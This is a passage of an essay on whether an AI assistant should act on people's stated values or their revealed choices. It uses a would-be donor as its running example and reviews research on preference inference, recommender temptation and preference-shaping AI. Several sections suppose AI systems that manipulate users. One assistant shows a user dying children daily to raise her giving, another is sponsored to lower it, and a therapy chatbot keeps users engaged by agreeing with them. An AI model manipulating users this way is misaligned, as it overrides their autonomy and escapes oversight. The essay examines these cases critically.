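The same bias affects judgements about weakness of will. Newman and colleagues cite May and Holton's finding that people are less inclined to call someone weak-willed for giving in to a desire if they think the desire is good. They also describe an experiment with two versions of a character called Jim. One believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to an urge to discriminate, and the other believes in discrimination but sometimes gives in to an urge to treat people equally. Each wishes he could get rid of his urge. Participants tended to say that the second Jim valued equality, but not that the first valued discrimination. Newman and colleagues attribute such results to a general belief that everyone has a good true self.

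*Addiction, Identity, Morality* found a similar pattern in stories about drug use. People judged a character to be further from his true self when a drug made him morally worse than when it made him better, whether or not the drug was good. According to the paper, other theories might explain its results. All of these participants judged strangers from a few lines of text, and someone who had known the woman for years might rely less on his own values.

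Still, liberals and conservatives gave opposite answers about the same fictional man, so they can't all have been inferring his true self from the facts alone. An observer who calls the woman weak-willed could check that judgement by imagining the opposite case, a man who believes, after careful thought, that his money should stay in the family. Every few months this man sends $500 to a famine charity, regrets it, and asks his bank to block the next payment. If the observer thinks that the woman's request to her bank shows what she really wants, but that the man's donations show his better nature, he is relying both times on the value he himself places on generosity, though he may be right to do so.

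## What an AI can infer from words and choices

An AI assistant would also need more than the woman's bank records to infer what she wants. The records show what she did, which depends both on what she wants and on how she makes decisions. If the assistant is wrong about how she decides, it will probably be wrong about what she wants.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a person's preferences from her behaviour. Computer scientists represent those preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action she might take in each situation, and look for the function that best explains what she does. They usually assume that her choices reveal her preferences, apart from random slips, which implies that someone who gives 1% every year prefers to give 1%.

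### One record, three explanations

Each month the woman gives $50 and keeps the other $450. If giving that $450 would reduce her satisfaction by 10 units today and bring her a reward six months later, at least three kinds of people in her position would also keep it.

| | Reward when it arrives | What it is worth today | Value of giving today | Value in January of giving in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
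| She cares less about the poor | 8.4 | 8.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| She is steadily impatient | 14 | 14 × 0.918⁶ ≈ 8.4 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| She is present-biased | 14 | 14 × 0.6 = 8.4 | −1.6 | 2.4 |

*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) gives a formula that covers all three. A delay of *t* periods multiplies the value of a reward by *βδᵗ*, where *β* represents present bias and *δ* (delta) represents steady impatience. The steadily impatient woman has a *δ* of 0.918 a month and no present bias, while the present-biased woman has a *β* of 0.6 and no steady impatience.

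Changing the price of giving wouldn't help the assistant tell the three apart. If a matching scheme made the same gift cheaper, all three would start giving once the cost fell below 8.4 units. Yet they need different things from an assistant. The first would lose by giving, and the third would gain 4 units if her present bias is a mistake. It isn't clear whether the second is making a mistake. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that anyone who infers rewards from behaviour must either assume a discount rate or estimate it along with the rewards.

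If a woman signs a binding order in January to give in March, she may be present-biased, or she may have signed to feel generous. The assistant would still have to assume something about why she signed.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't identify a person's preferences by choosing the simplest theory that fits her behaviour. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. It assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

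Any reward function at all can fit her behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and just produces what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the pair. Three absurd explanations are then among the simplest:

- She wants nothing and merely behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
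- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst option.

The second is an extreme version of revealed preference. All three are short because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation has to include details of her biases, such as how irrelevant numbers can influence what people are willing to pay, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible explanations are longer. They also show that reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and the explanation about equally simple. So even the preference for simple explanations can't rule out that the woman wants to harm the poor and sends them $600 a year because she is very bad at achieving her goals.

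They conclude that observation alone isn't enough, and that an observer also needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Shared assumptions are enough to rule out the woman who wants to harm the poor, but not to choose between the woman who cares less and the woman who is present-biased, because both are ordinary people. Caplan and Alexander presumably agree about most of human nature and still disagree about the drinker.

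Knowing how a person reached a decision might help reveal what they wanted. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know what the labels in the code meant, and nobody can reliably tell what the corresponding processes in a brain represent.

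An AI can also misjudge what people want if it influences the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from the sales that they like the products. The assistant would make the same mistake if it set up the $500 donation itself and then treated the woman's failure to cancel as proof that she wanted it.

### Assuming that people give in to temptation

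An AI can still start from an assumption about how people go wrong and infer their preferences from there. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already tried this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They had in mind people like a daily smoker who regrets smoking and wishes to quit. A program that treated his smoking as a sensible choice plus random error might predict his behavior well and still be wrong about what he values.

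In one study, imaginary people walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but stops at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Beth takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. A program compared many possible walkers, who differed in how much they liked each place, how steeply they discounted the future, whether they foresaw their own temptations and how randomly they chose, and calculated which best explained the walks. Alice probably prefers the café, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

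In another example, someone chose the doughnut shop two times out of three, and the program still gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A program that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The 59% is only slightly above even odds and depends on the programmers' assumptions. But people seem to reason similarly. When 120 people rated explanations of walks like Alice's and Beth's, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it, although they had first seen evidence that the walker liked the café.

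Alice's route is the most useful evidence about her. The woman's bank records show only where the money ended up, but an assistant that could see the woman's screen might learn more. If she typed $500 into the donation form and changed it to $50 before submitting it, that would be a little like heading for the café.

Later mathematical work is less encouraging. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied people whose impatience isn't steady, so their preferences can change merely because time passes. They found that even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how such a person discounts the future, an observer generally can't learn enough from her behaviour to work out what would be best for her.

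In their example, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a third. A woman can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, and then exercise, which has a reward of −16 followed by a benefit of 30. She buys the membership but then doesn't exercise. A second woman could behave identically because she likes being a member and gets nothing out of exercise.

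| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward from exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, judged beforehand | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, judged at the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Total without discounting, if she exercises | 13 | 0 |
| Total without discounting, if she goes home | −1 | 1 |

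Suppose each woman judges the purchase by the best plan open to her and expects to follow that plan. Both buy the membership and then go home. Because they put the same values on their options, they would behave alike even if both sometimes chose at random. But a friend who made them go to the gym would help the first woman and annoy the second.

So present bias and a taste for looking athletic can produce the same record. Watching both women in a different setting, such as a gym that keeps its memberships secret, might show which explanation fits which woman. Skalse and Abate also point out that when preferences change over time, it is unclear what "best" means. The same difficulty arises in choosing between a donor's requests in January and in March.

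### Watching more and enjoying it less

Online platforms have this problem on a much larger scale, because they can easily measure how long people watch but not whether they are glad they did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to benefit its users and treats the time they spend on it as a sign of benefit. Each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one, much like the doer and the planner.

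Suppose the woman opens an app to watch videos about kitchens. After each video, there is a chance *q* that her reflective system still has something to gain from another. While it does, each video is worth *v* to her on average, but watching it means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Each video also has a chance *p* of triggering her impulsive system, which makes her watch the next one automatically. Her reflective system can decide to leave only when that doesn't happen.

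Her session has two parts. In the first, she is watching videos that her reflective system wants. She watches one for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Each brings her *v* − *W*. In the second part, her reflective system has had enough, and she continues only while her impulsive system is held. This adds *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, or *p*/(1 − *p*), further videos, each of which costs her *W* and gives her reflective system nothing. So on average:

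session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

reflective benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, her reflective system doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching, when *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8.

| *p* | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Reflective benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
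| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Her sessions nearly triple in length while the benefit falls by nine-tenths, and then she suddenly stops using the app. Session length would have given the platform no warning, because her sessions would also grow from five videos to nine if she had simply found more that she wanted to watch, with *p* staying at 0 and *q* rising to 8/9. In that case her benefit would rise from 10 to 18 rather than fall to 6.

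Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell these cases apart. A platform could ask people how much they had wanted to watch. If the woman says five videos and watched nine, the four extra imply a *p* of 0.8. The platform could also insert breaks and see whether people leave as soon as they get one, or check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer. These are sensible ideas, but a survey answer is another stated preference, and she may say five because it sounds better than nine.

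The model also can't show that the reflective system is the real person, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume this, openly treating its preferences as the "actual" ones. Their formula for the benefit leaves out how the impulsive system also benefits from the videos. Suppose each extra video gave the woman pleasure worth 1.5 units and the platform counted it. The four extra videos at a *p* of 0.8 would then add 6 units and take away 4, and she would be better off for having stayed.

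### Telling value from temptation

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) look at which item a person picks rather than how long she stays. Each item has some "enrichment", which is what she really wants from it, and some "temptation", which is its immediate appeal. Both influence what she chooses and how she rates it afterwards. Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people think harder when rating.

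Suppose the woman puts a weight of 40% on enrichment when she chooses and 80% when she rates.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary about a clinic | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Kitchen makeover show | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

She watches the makeover show but rates the documentary higher. The rating score minus the choice score is always 0.4 times the difference between enrichment and temptation. So the documentary's gap of 2.8 means it is 7 points more enriching than tempting, and the show's gap of −2 means it is 5 points more tempting than enriching. A real platform records only picks and ratings, so it has to estimate the scores and the weights from many of them.

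The method depends heavily on the assumption about ratings. If people put more weight on enrichment when choosing than when rating, the same data would mean that the makeover show was the enriching one. If the woman praises the documentary mainly because she would like to be the sort of person who enjoys it, the platform will wrongly treat her praise as evidence that it enriches her.

Even a platform that knew what enriched her shouldn't always recommend it, because she might not choose it. A co-author of the paper ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, returned the DVD unwatched four months later, and saw the film only on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. Suppose the woman's alternative this evening is to scroll through her phone, with a choice score of 5 and an enrichment of 1. She will scroll if the platform offers her only the documentary, but if it offers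 the makeover show, she will watch that and get an enrichment of 3. If her alternative is instead to call her mother, with the same choice score and an enrichment of 8, the platform should not offer the show. An assistant that followed this reasoning might suggest that she give $150 a month, because she would refuse to give $500.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what a user must do to get better recommendations from an algorithm that tries to keep her engaged. In this model, her reflective system decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive system determines how long she stays. What she opens can therefore reveal her interests even when the time she spends on it is misleading.

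Suppose makeover videos hold her for ten minutes and videos about the clinic for four, although she gets more out of the clinic videos. If she opens everything, the algorithm will show her makeovers. For makeovers to bring in less viewing time per recommendation than the clinic videos, she has to open fewer than 40% of them, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each time she skips one, she gives up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. The required foresight can be considerable, but a small extra effort to signal her preference, such as a click that does nothing except show that she isn't interested, can reduce it a lot.

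The work therefore falls most heavily on impatient people, who probably need it most. The model also assumes that people decide fully rationally what to open. That seems doubtful for many people late at night, though a woman who spends months planning a kitchen may open every makeover video deliberately. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot could keep people talking by agreeing with them, even if this delayed their progress.

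### Instructions or past choices

A person can tell an AI what she wants instead of leaving it to guess. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well this works. They had 267 American adults choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. Later, they had the participants make their own choices in 13 new pairs. One version of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 received only a participant's past choices, and another received only the instructions.

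The version with the past choices correctly predicted 74% of the later ones, compared with 71% for the version with the instructions. A version given no information about the participant got 65% right, so neither source added very much. As few as two past choices could be as useful as the average set of instructions. The instructions seem to have been less useful because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. When the AI wrote the instructions from the same past choices, accuracy rose to 73%.

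Participants were also poor at judging which version was more accurate. When they had to choose one to act for them, 56% chose the more accurate one, excluding ties, which is not significantly better than chance.

Ellis and Huang also gave the AI models both kinds of information. When the two implied different choices, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49%. If this difference holds outside lotteries, whether an assistant relies on the woman's words or her bank records may depend partly on which company made it.

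But the experiment can't show which of the two an assistant should believe, because it uses the later choices as the right answers. Suppose someone scored two assistants on how well they predicted the woman's giving over the next year. One reads her bank records and correctly predicts $50 every month, while the other reads "I want to give 10%" and wrongly predicts $500. Their scores would be the same whether she was managing her image or sincerely trying to give more and failing. If the scorer instead used what she says each January as the right answer, the second assistant would score higher.

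Lotteries also involve little temptation, and few people choose one to look good, so the participants had little reason to say one thing and do another. Ellis and Huang mention present bias and social desirability as subjects for future research, and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

### Trying to impress a machine

How much the assistant should trust the woman's words also depends on whether she tries to impress it. People often seem less concerned about their image when they think no human is listening. In 2014, Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer ran the interviewer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and tried less hard to make a good impression, than those who believed a person controlled it.

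In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2022), Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal paid people according to the coin tosses they reported. Participants cheated about three times as much when reporting to a machine as when reporting to a person. They were especially reluctant to claim unlikely runs of luck to a person, which suggests they were worried about how they would look. So people may care less about how they look to a machine without being more truthful to it, at least when lying earns them money.

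The woman has little to gain from lying to her assistant about wanting to give 10%. Telling her friends costs her nothing, but telling an assistant that can move her money and will act on her answer may cost her $5,400 a year. Her words to the assistant are therefore better evidence of what she wants than the same words to her friends, provided she knows the assistant will act on them.

People still try to impress a machine when its assessment matters to them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, 2025) reported that people who expected an AI to assess them, for example for a job, presented themselves as more analytical and less emotional, apparently because they believed an AI would value those qualities. The woman might assume that a polite, well-informed assistant approves of generosity, especially if it has just told her about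 malaria. She might also worry that her husband will read the conversation, and even if nobody else read it, she might want to seem generous to herself.

None of these experiments involved people talking to a personal assistant about generosity they kept failing to practise, so it is hard to say how much of her stated 10% the woman would still endorse in private. The assistant could learn something by telling her exactly who can see her answer and when the first $500 will leave her account, then asking her again.

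## Which preferences an AI should act on

Suppose the assistant asks again on those terms. The woman says yes in January, but in March she begs it to stop the payments. The assistant then knows about as much as anyone could about her words and her conduct, but it still needs a rule for choosing between them.

### Five candidate rules

The assistant could follow her conduct and leave the gift at $50 a month. The best argument for this is that it keeps other people's opinions out of her affairs. Jonathan Klick, in his Cato Unbound essay, admits that economics has no easy answer to whether actions or words show what someone wants. But he thinks anyone who says "of course" people want to save more or be thinner is imposing a judgement from outside. The rule fails when something other than a person's values drives her choices. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*,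 point out that a woman who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

Following her professed values would mean giving $500. The case for doing so is that she can explain her reasons only in words, and if the assistant misunderstands her, she can correct it in a sentence. But people also profess values because others expect them to. If she first said 10% at a dinner where everyone else was saying it, the assistant would be spending $5,400 a year because of a remark she may have made only to fit in.

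An assistant that sided with the planner would obey the January request and ignore the March one. The planner considers the woman's whole life, so this should leave her with fewer regrets. But a real planner, unlike the one in the equations, can forget in January how much a family holiday is worth in July. If the assistant always sides with the planner, the woman may keep postponing things until her children have left home.

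The assistant could also ask what she would endorse if she were calm and well informed and had thought the matter through. This rule can correct mistakes that the other rules would copy, such as a false belief that the clinic wastes its money. But the assistant would have to imagine the woman in that state, and what it imagines might reflect its training more than her. Špecián adds that knowledge can change what people experience as well as what they believe. Wine tastes different to an expert, so an expert's ranking is a poor guide to what a beginner would enjoy. Similarly, the woman might want to give 30% after a month at the clinic, but that doesn't show that she wants to give that much now.

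Finally, the assistant could count her wish to look generous as a separate preference. The quiet-exit experiment showed that people pay to protect their image, and wanting respect is not shameful. But an efficient assistant would satisfy the wish by looking for the smallest gift that earns the most credit, and perhaps drafting a post about it. This would mislead her friends, and she could hardly ask for it openly without spoiling the effect.

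### The case for the conscious mind

Although Scott Alexander argued that the cynical and naive theories describe the same mind, he sides with the conscious mind in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* because it is "potentially rational, informed by morality, and qualia-laden" (it has experiences). He thinks the unconscious mind is none of these things. He suggests in a footnote that when the two disagree, the conscious mind usually has the person's own goals, while the unconscious mind has the "goals" of her genes, or aims that mattered to her distant ancestors.

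His example is a wealthy environmentalist who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her SUV and is usually too lazy to sort her recycling. A cynic would say she prefers the SUV and that her politics are for show. Someone who sides with her conscious mind would say she really wants conservation, and that a tax suits her because it doesn't depend on her willpower.

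The argument's best point is about reasoning. If the clinic closes, the woman's conscious mind can find another one. It can also work out whether she can afford 10% and answer the assistant's objections, while whatever makes her reach for the kitchen brochure can't do any of these things.

But a mind that can reason may still reason from bad premises. Huckleberry Finn's conscious mind had absorbed the morality of slave owners, and an assistant that sided with it would have helped him turn Jim in. So Alexander's rule seems to need the condition that the person's morality isn't terrible. An assistant applying this condition would rely on its own moral judgement as well as the person's.

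Social pressure is a problem for a different reason. Alexander mentions in his essay that some people call the conscious mind the brain's "public relations officer". If they are right, being informed by morality may often mean knowing what other people will praise. Suppose a father would be crushed to hear that his son didn't want to run the family firm, so the son tells everyone, including himself, that he does. If he keeps missing the training course, his absences may be better evidence of what he wants than anything he says.

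The assistant can partly allow for this by asking the woman in private, mentioning that plenty of decent people say no, and seeing whether she still professes the value. If she does, Alexander's reason for trusting the conscious mind is a good one. Otherwise, the assistant has mainly learned what her friends admire.

### Is there a rational self to uncover?

Asking what someone would endorse on reflection assumes that they have a preference for reflection to find. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought a version of this assumption into public policy with "libertarian paternalism", the proposal that governments and employers should arrange choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves", while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Špecián argues that this requires some preferences to count as true, since otherwise nobody could say which choices were mistakes.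 He contrasts it with perfectionism, which replaces a person's own goals with supposedly better ones. An assistant that gave away the $500 would be a paternalist if it did so because the woman wants to give, and a perfectionist if it did so because giving is good.

Economists have suggested filters for finding true preferences. Beshears and colleagues distrust choices that are passive, complicated, spread over time, made with little experience or swayed by marketing. Hunt Allcott and Sunstein would rely on choices that are informed, considered and active, and on long-run choices when people are present-biased. Under either filter, the woman's $50 a month would count for less, at least if it is a standing payment she set up years ago and never reviewed. Špecián replies that few choices would pass strict versions of these tests, and that any cut-off for "informed enough" is arbitrary.

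In a 2016 paper, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this kind of filtering "preference purification" and criticized the model of a person behind it, a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They saw no good psychological reason to believe in this inner agent. The model assumes that the agent has consistent preferences and the shell causes errors, so an economist who removes the errors will find out what the person truly wants.

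One of Thaler and Sunstein's favourite examples is a cafeteria where the display affects what people choose. Joe takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He knows what cake is and how fattening it is, but seeing it first makes him want it more. Even if perfect information, unlimited attention and flawless logic removed all his errors, he might still want whatever he saw first, because logic doesn't determine how much anyone should want cake.

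Unlike Joe, the woman has an opinion about her own inconsistency. In January she says that the March request will be a mistake, and by April she says that it was one. Because she says so herself, the assistant can take this seriously without believing in a hidden rational agent. But Špecián warns that the "reasonable" long-run self may be mostly a public persona, and that siding with it could mean nudging people to live out the story they tell others.

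Klick's objection is simpler: the market already sells commitment devices to people who want them, and anyone who can design better ones should "cash in on that insight". This is a fair challenge to a government, but it hardly applies to an assistant that offers a standing order, since that is the kind of product he recommends. He also concedes that choosing a helpful default is reasonable when opting out is very easy, but he worries that officials tend to remove the opt-out once many people use it. A company that boasted about how much its users gave to charity might likewise make the cancel button harder to find.

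Thaler and Sunstein reply that influence is often unavoidable. Somebody has to put a cafeteria's food in some order, and an employer has to decide what happens to workers who never return the pension form. This reply is strong for cafeterias and pensions but weaker for the assistant, which can leave in place a payment the woman arranged herself.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered a more theoretical answer in 2009 that doesn't need an inner agent. They start from all of a person's choices, including those that conflict. Some features of a situation, such as the order of the food or the date of the decision, affect what people choose but, in an outsider's view, shouldn't affect which option is better for them. Bernheim and Rangel call these "ancillary conditions". They count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available,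 whatever the ancillary conditions.

Suppose the woman can set the March gift at $500, $50 or nothing. In January she chooses $500, and in March she chooses $50. Neither amount is unambiguously better, because she has chosen each when the other was available. But she never chooses to give nothing, so both amounts are better than nothing. If her card expires and the payment fails, the assistant can safely renew the $50 gift, but it has no similar justification for raising the gift to $500.

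Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the assistant could discard everything she chose in March, it would go with $500, but in March she understands her options perfectly well and wants something else. Edelman and colleagues argue more generally that preferences alone don't determine which conditions are ancillary or what full information would be. Those decisions depend on outside judgements about what is good for people.

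The critics therefore seem to be right that no filter can turn inconsistent choices into a true preference without a value judgement. Bernheim and Rangel's method is still useful because it shows when an assistant can act without making that judgement. The assistant can't avoid it in the choice between $50 and $500, which is a good reason to give the decision back to her.

### A decision for the woman who means to give 10%

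The assistant can set up the $500 donation without asking, leave the gift at $50, or privately offer her a standing order that she can cancel. The losses in this table are invented. Each shows how far short of her best result an option would leave her if a given reading were correct.

| | Image management | Weakness of will | Dual self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate automatically | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 4 |
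| Offer privately | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An automatic donation carries a 1-unit penalty even if the woman is weak-willed, because she would rather have been asked. On the dual-self reading, the best result is a compromise she picks herself, perhaps $200 a month, so giving $500 is too much and $50 too little.

The last row includes an assumed loss of 1 unit for the bother of being asked, whichever reading is correct. The image manager says no and loses nothing else. The weak-willed woman accepts seven times out of eight, so her expected loss is 1 + 8/8 = 2. The woman with two selves agrees to a compromise half the time, so her expected loss is 1 + 4/2 = 3.

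If the three readings are equally likely, the average loss is 5.3 for donating automatically, 4 for doing nothing and 2 for offering. Offering does well because her answer depends on which reading is true, so the assistant doesn't have to know beforehand. Doing nothing is better than offering only when the chance of image management is above 78%, and donating automatically is better than offering only when the chance of weak will is above 85%, assuming in each case that the other two readings are equally likely.

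The result changes if asking creates an audience. Suppose her husband can read the conversation, or she thinks the assistant will judge her. An image manager may then accept to look good, which leaves her about as badly off as an automatic donation would. If she accepts with probability *a*, her expected loss rises from 1 to 1 + 9*a*, and the average loss from offering becomes 2 + 3*a*. If *a* exceeds two-thirds, the assistant would do better to say nothing. In Exley and Naecker's experiment, 65% of students put money at risk when the choice was public. Those students weren't all managing their image, but the figure suggests an awkwardly timed offer could easily do more harm than good.

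She may also tire of being asked. An image manager always refuses a private offer and the others refuse less often, so a refusal raises the chance that she is an image manager from 33% to 62%. Leaving her alone then has an expected loss of 1.8, and asking again has one of 1.7. A second offer is therefore barely worthwhile, and it becomes a mistake if it annoys her even a fifth more than the first. After two refusals, the expected loss is 0.9 for leaving her alone and 1.4 for asking. These figures assume that she considers each offer afresh. People who have refused once will probably refuse again, so in practice the assistant should stop even sooner.

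The standing order does little for a present-biased woman if she can stop a payment on the day it is due, because she will stop it in March. If cancelling instead takes effect a month later, her decision in March is about the April gift. With the earlier numbers, that gift is worth 2.4 to her if she is present-biased, so she lets the order continue. If she simply cares less about the poor, it is worth −1.6, so she cancels and makes at most one unwanted payment. The notice period therefore protects her plan to give and helps show whether she has such a plan. The assistant would have to explain the notice period before she agrees, and make an exception if she lost her job.

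The table includes only the woman's losses, not those of the clinic's patients. If the assistant counted the patients' losses too, donating automatically might be the best option on every reading. But the assistant would then be a perfectionist, spending her money according to its own view of what is good.

### Later endorsement and how an AI could manufacture it

An assistant that talks to the woman every day may also change her preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so developers should limit how the systems do it.

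In their model, *θₜ* (theta) stands for everything a person prefers at time *t*, from passing urges to lasting values. It changes with what the AI does and how it presents her options. The AI tries to improve her well-being as best it can estimate it, but only within certain constraints. One of these is reflective endorsement:

*D*(*τ*; *θ_T*) < *ε*

Here *τ* (tau) is everything that happens up to a final time *T*. *D* measures how dissatisfied she would be with it, judged by her preferences at *T*, and *ε* (epsilon) is the most dissatisfaction the rule allows. The rule forbids an AI from following a course of action that she would later reject.

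The rule captures something people want from a good adviser, but whether the assistant has followed it depends on the date chosen for *T*. The assistant has broken the rule if *T* is the end of March, when the woman regrets the standing order, but not if it is the end of April, when she is grateful. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that the rule could require endorsement over a whole period instead. But a woman who changes her mind every spring would then reject any course of action at some point in the year.

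A worse problem is that the AI can change the preferences of the person who judges it. Suppose that in January the woman would give up 20 cents of her own to get a dollar to the poor. One assistant shows her a dying child every morning, and by December she would give up 100 cents. She looks back on a year of large donations and is glad. Another assistant, sponsored by a kitchen company, lowers the figure to zero. She is equally glad that she bought a marble worktop instead, so both assistants satisfy the endorsement rule.

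Kanwal and Tran respond with a second constraint, which they call bounded influence. It limits how far her expected preferences under the AI can differ from what they would have been under some baseline, both at any one time and in total over the whole period. If she would have stayed at 20 cents on her own and the AI may move her by at most 10 cents, both of these assistants break the rule.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a year of talking to a thoughtful friend who works at the clinic, which would have raised her to 60 cents. The charitable assistant is now 40 cents away and the kitchen company's is 60 cents away. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting, and for a tutoring program it might be a human tutor. They also admit that comparing with no intervention is a poor standard when the person's existing preferences come from something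 like addiction. Choosing a baseline is another value judgement, because it means deciding which influences on a person are normal.

A cautious rule would permit only actions that are at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule of this kind from Micah Carroll and colleagues, and object that it would often lead an assistant to do nothing, because inaction always passes. Under this rule, the assistant would leave the woman at $50 a month because, in some possible future, she would have resented giving more.

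A person's endorsement can also grow without anyone trying to manipulate them. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. So if the woman accepts the standing order in January and is happy with it in December, her happiness is only modest evidence that she wanted it all along.

One safeguard would be for the assistant to ask for her consent in January, after explaining exactly what it plans to show her and why, and to ask her in December whether she is glad. She would probably refuse the pictures of dying children in January, because few people would agree to see them every morning. But an AI that had known her for years could have influenced her beforehand so that she would agree. Nothing she says can fully rule this out, so somebody else needs to be able to check what the assistant has been showing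 her.

### Recording the reasons behind a preference

Edelman and colleagues think the underlying mistake is to represent what people care about as a ranking of options. A ranking can show that the woman puts $500 for the clinic above a kitchen, but not her reason, which is that she wants fewer children to die of malaria. They propose "thick models of value", which would include people's reasons and how their values support one another. They aim to distinguish values from fads and addictions, and considered changes in values from those caused by pressure or manipulation.

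An assistant with such a model would know to suggest another clinic if malaria disappeared from the clinic's district. If the woman wanted the kitchen so that she could cook for her frail mother, it would see that caring about people might also favour the kitchen. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about health, and the assistant clarifies that she means vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

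Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Such models would also need a way to decide what counts as a value, and the paper suggests distinguishing what most people would recognize as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes. By that standard, generosity is a value and marble is a taste, so the model would favour the 10% before it had learned anything about the woman. Observers show the same bias when they take whatever they approve of in someone to be that person's true self. The standard also depends on what most people believe, and most of Huck's neighbours would have called returning Jim a matter of responsibility.

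### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

The companies that build assistants have mostly written their rules in ordinary prose. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, lists five things, unranked, that Claude should balance when helping someone: the person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated background standards, autonomy and wellbeing.

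Anthropic wants Claude to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", and not only to immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It also says that users have a right to decide things within their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about such a decision but should respect it. Claude should not assume too much about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic also says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those "a person would endorse on reflection". This test applies only to reliance and does not give Claude a general licence to replace what people ask for with what they would ask for after reflection.

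Under these rules, Claude shouldn't set up the $500 donation unasked, but it could reasonably offer a standing order. When the woman begs it to cancel in March, it could remind her of what she said in January and then cancel, unless she had agreed to a notice period. Anthropic also says it doesn't want Claude to moralize at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, or to ask more clarifying questions than a simple task needs. Both are reasons not to raise the subject every month.

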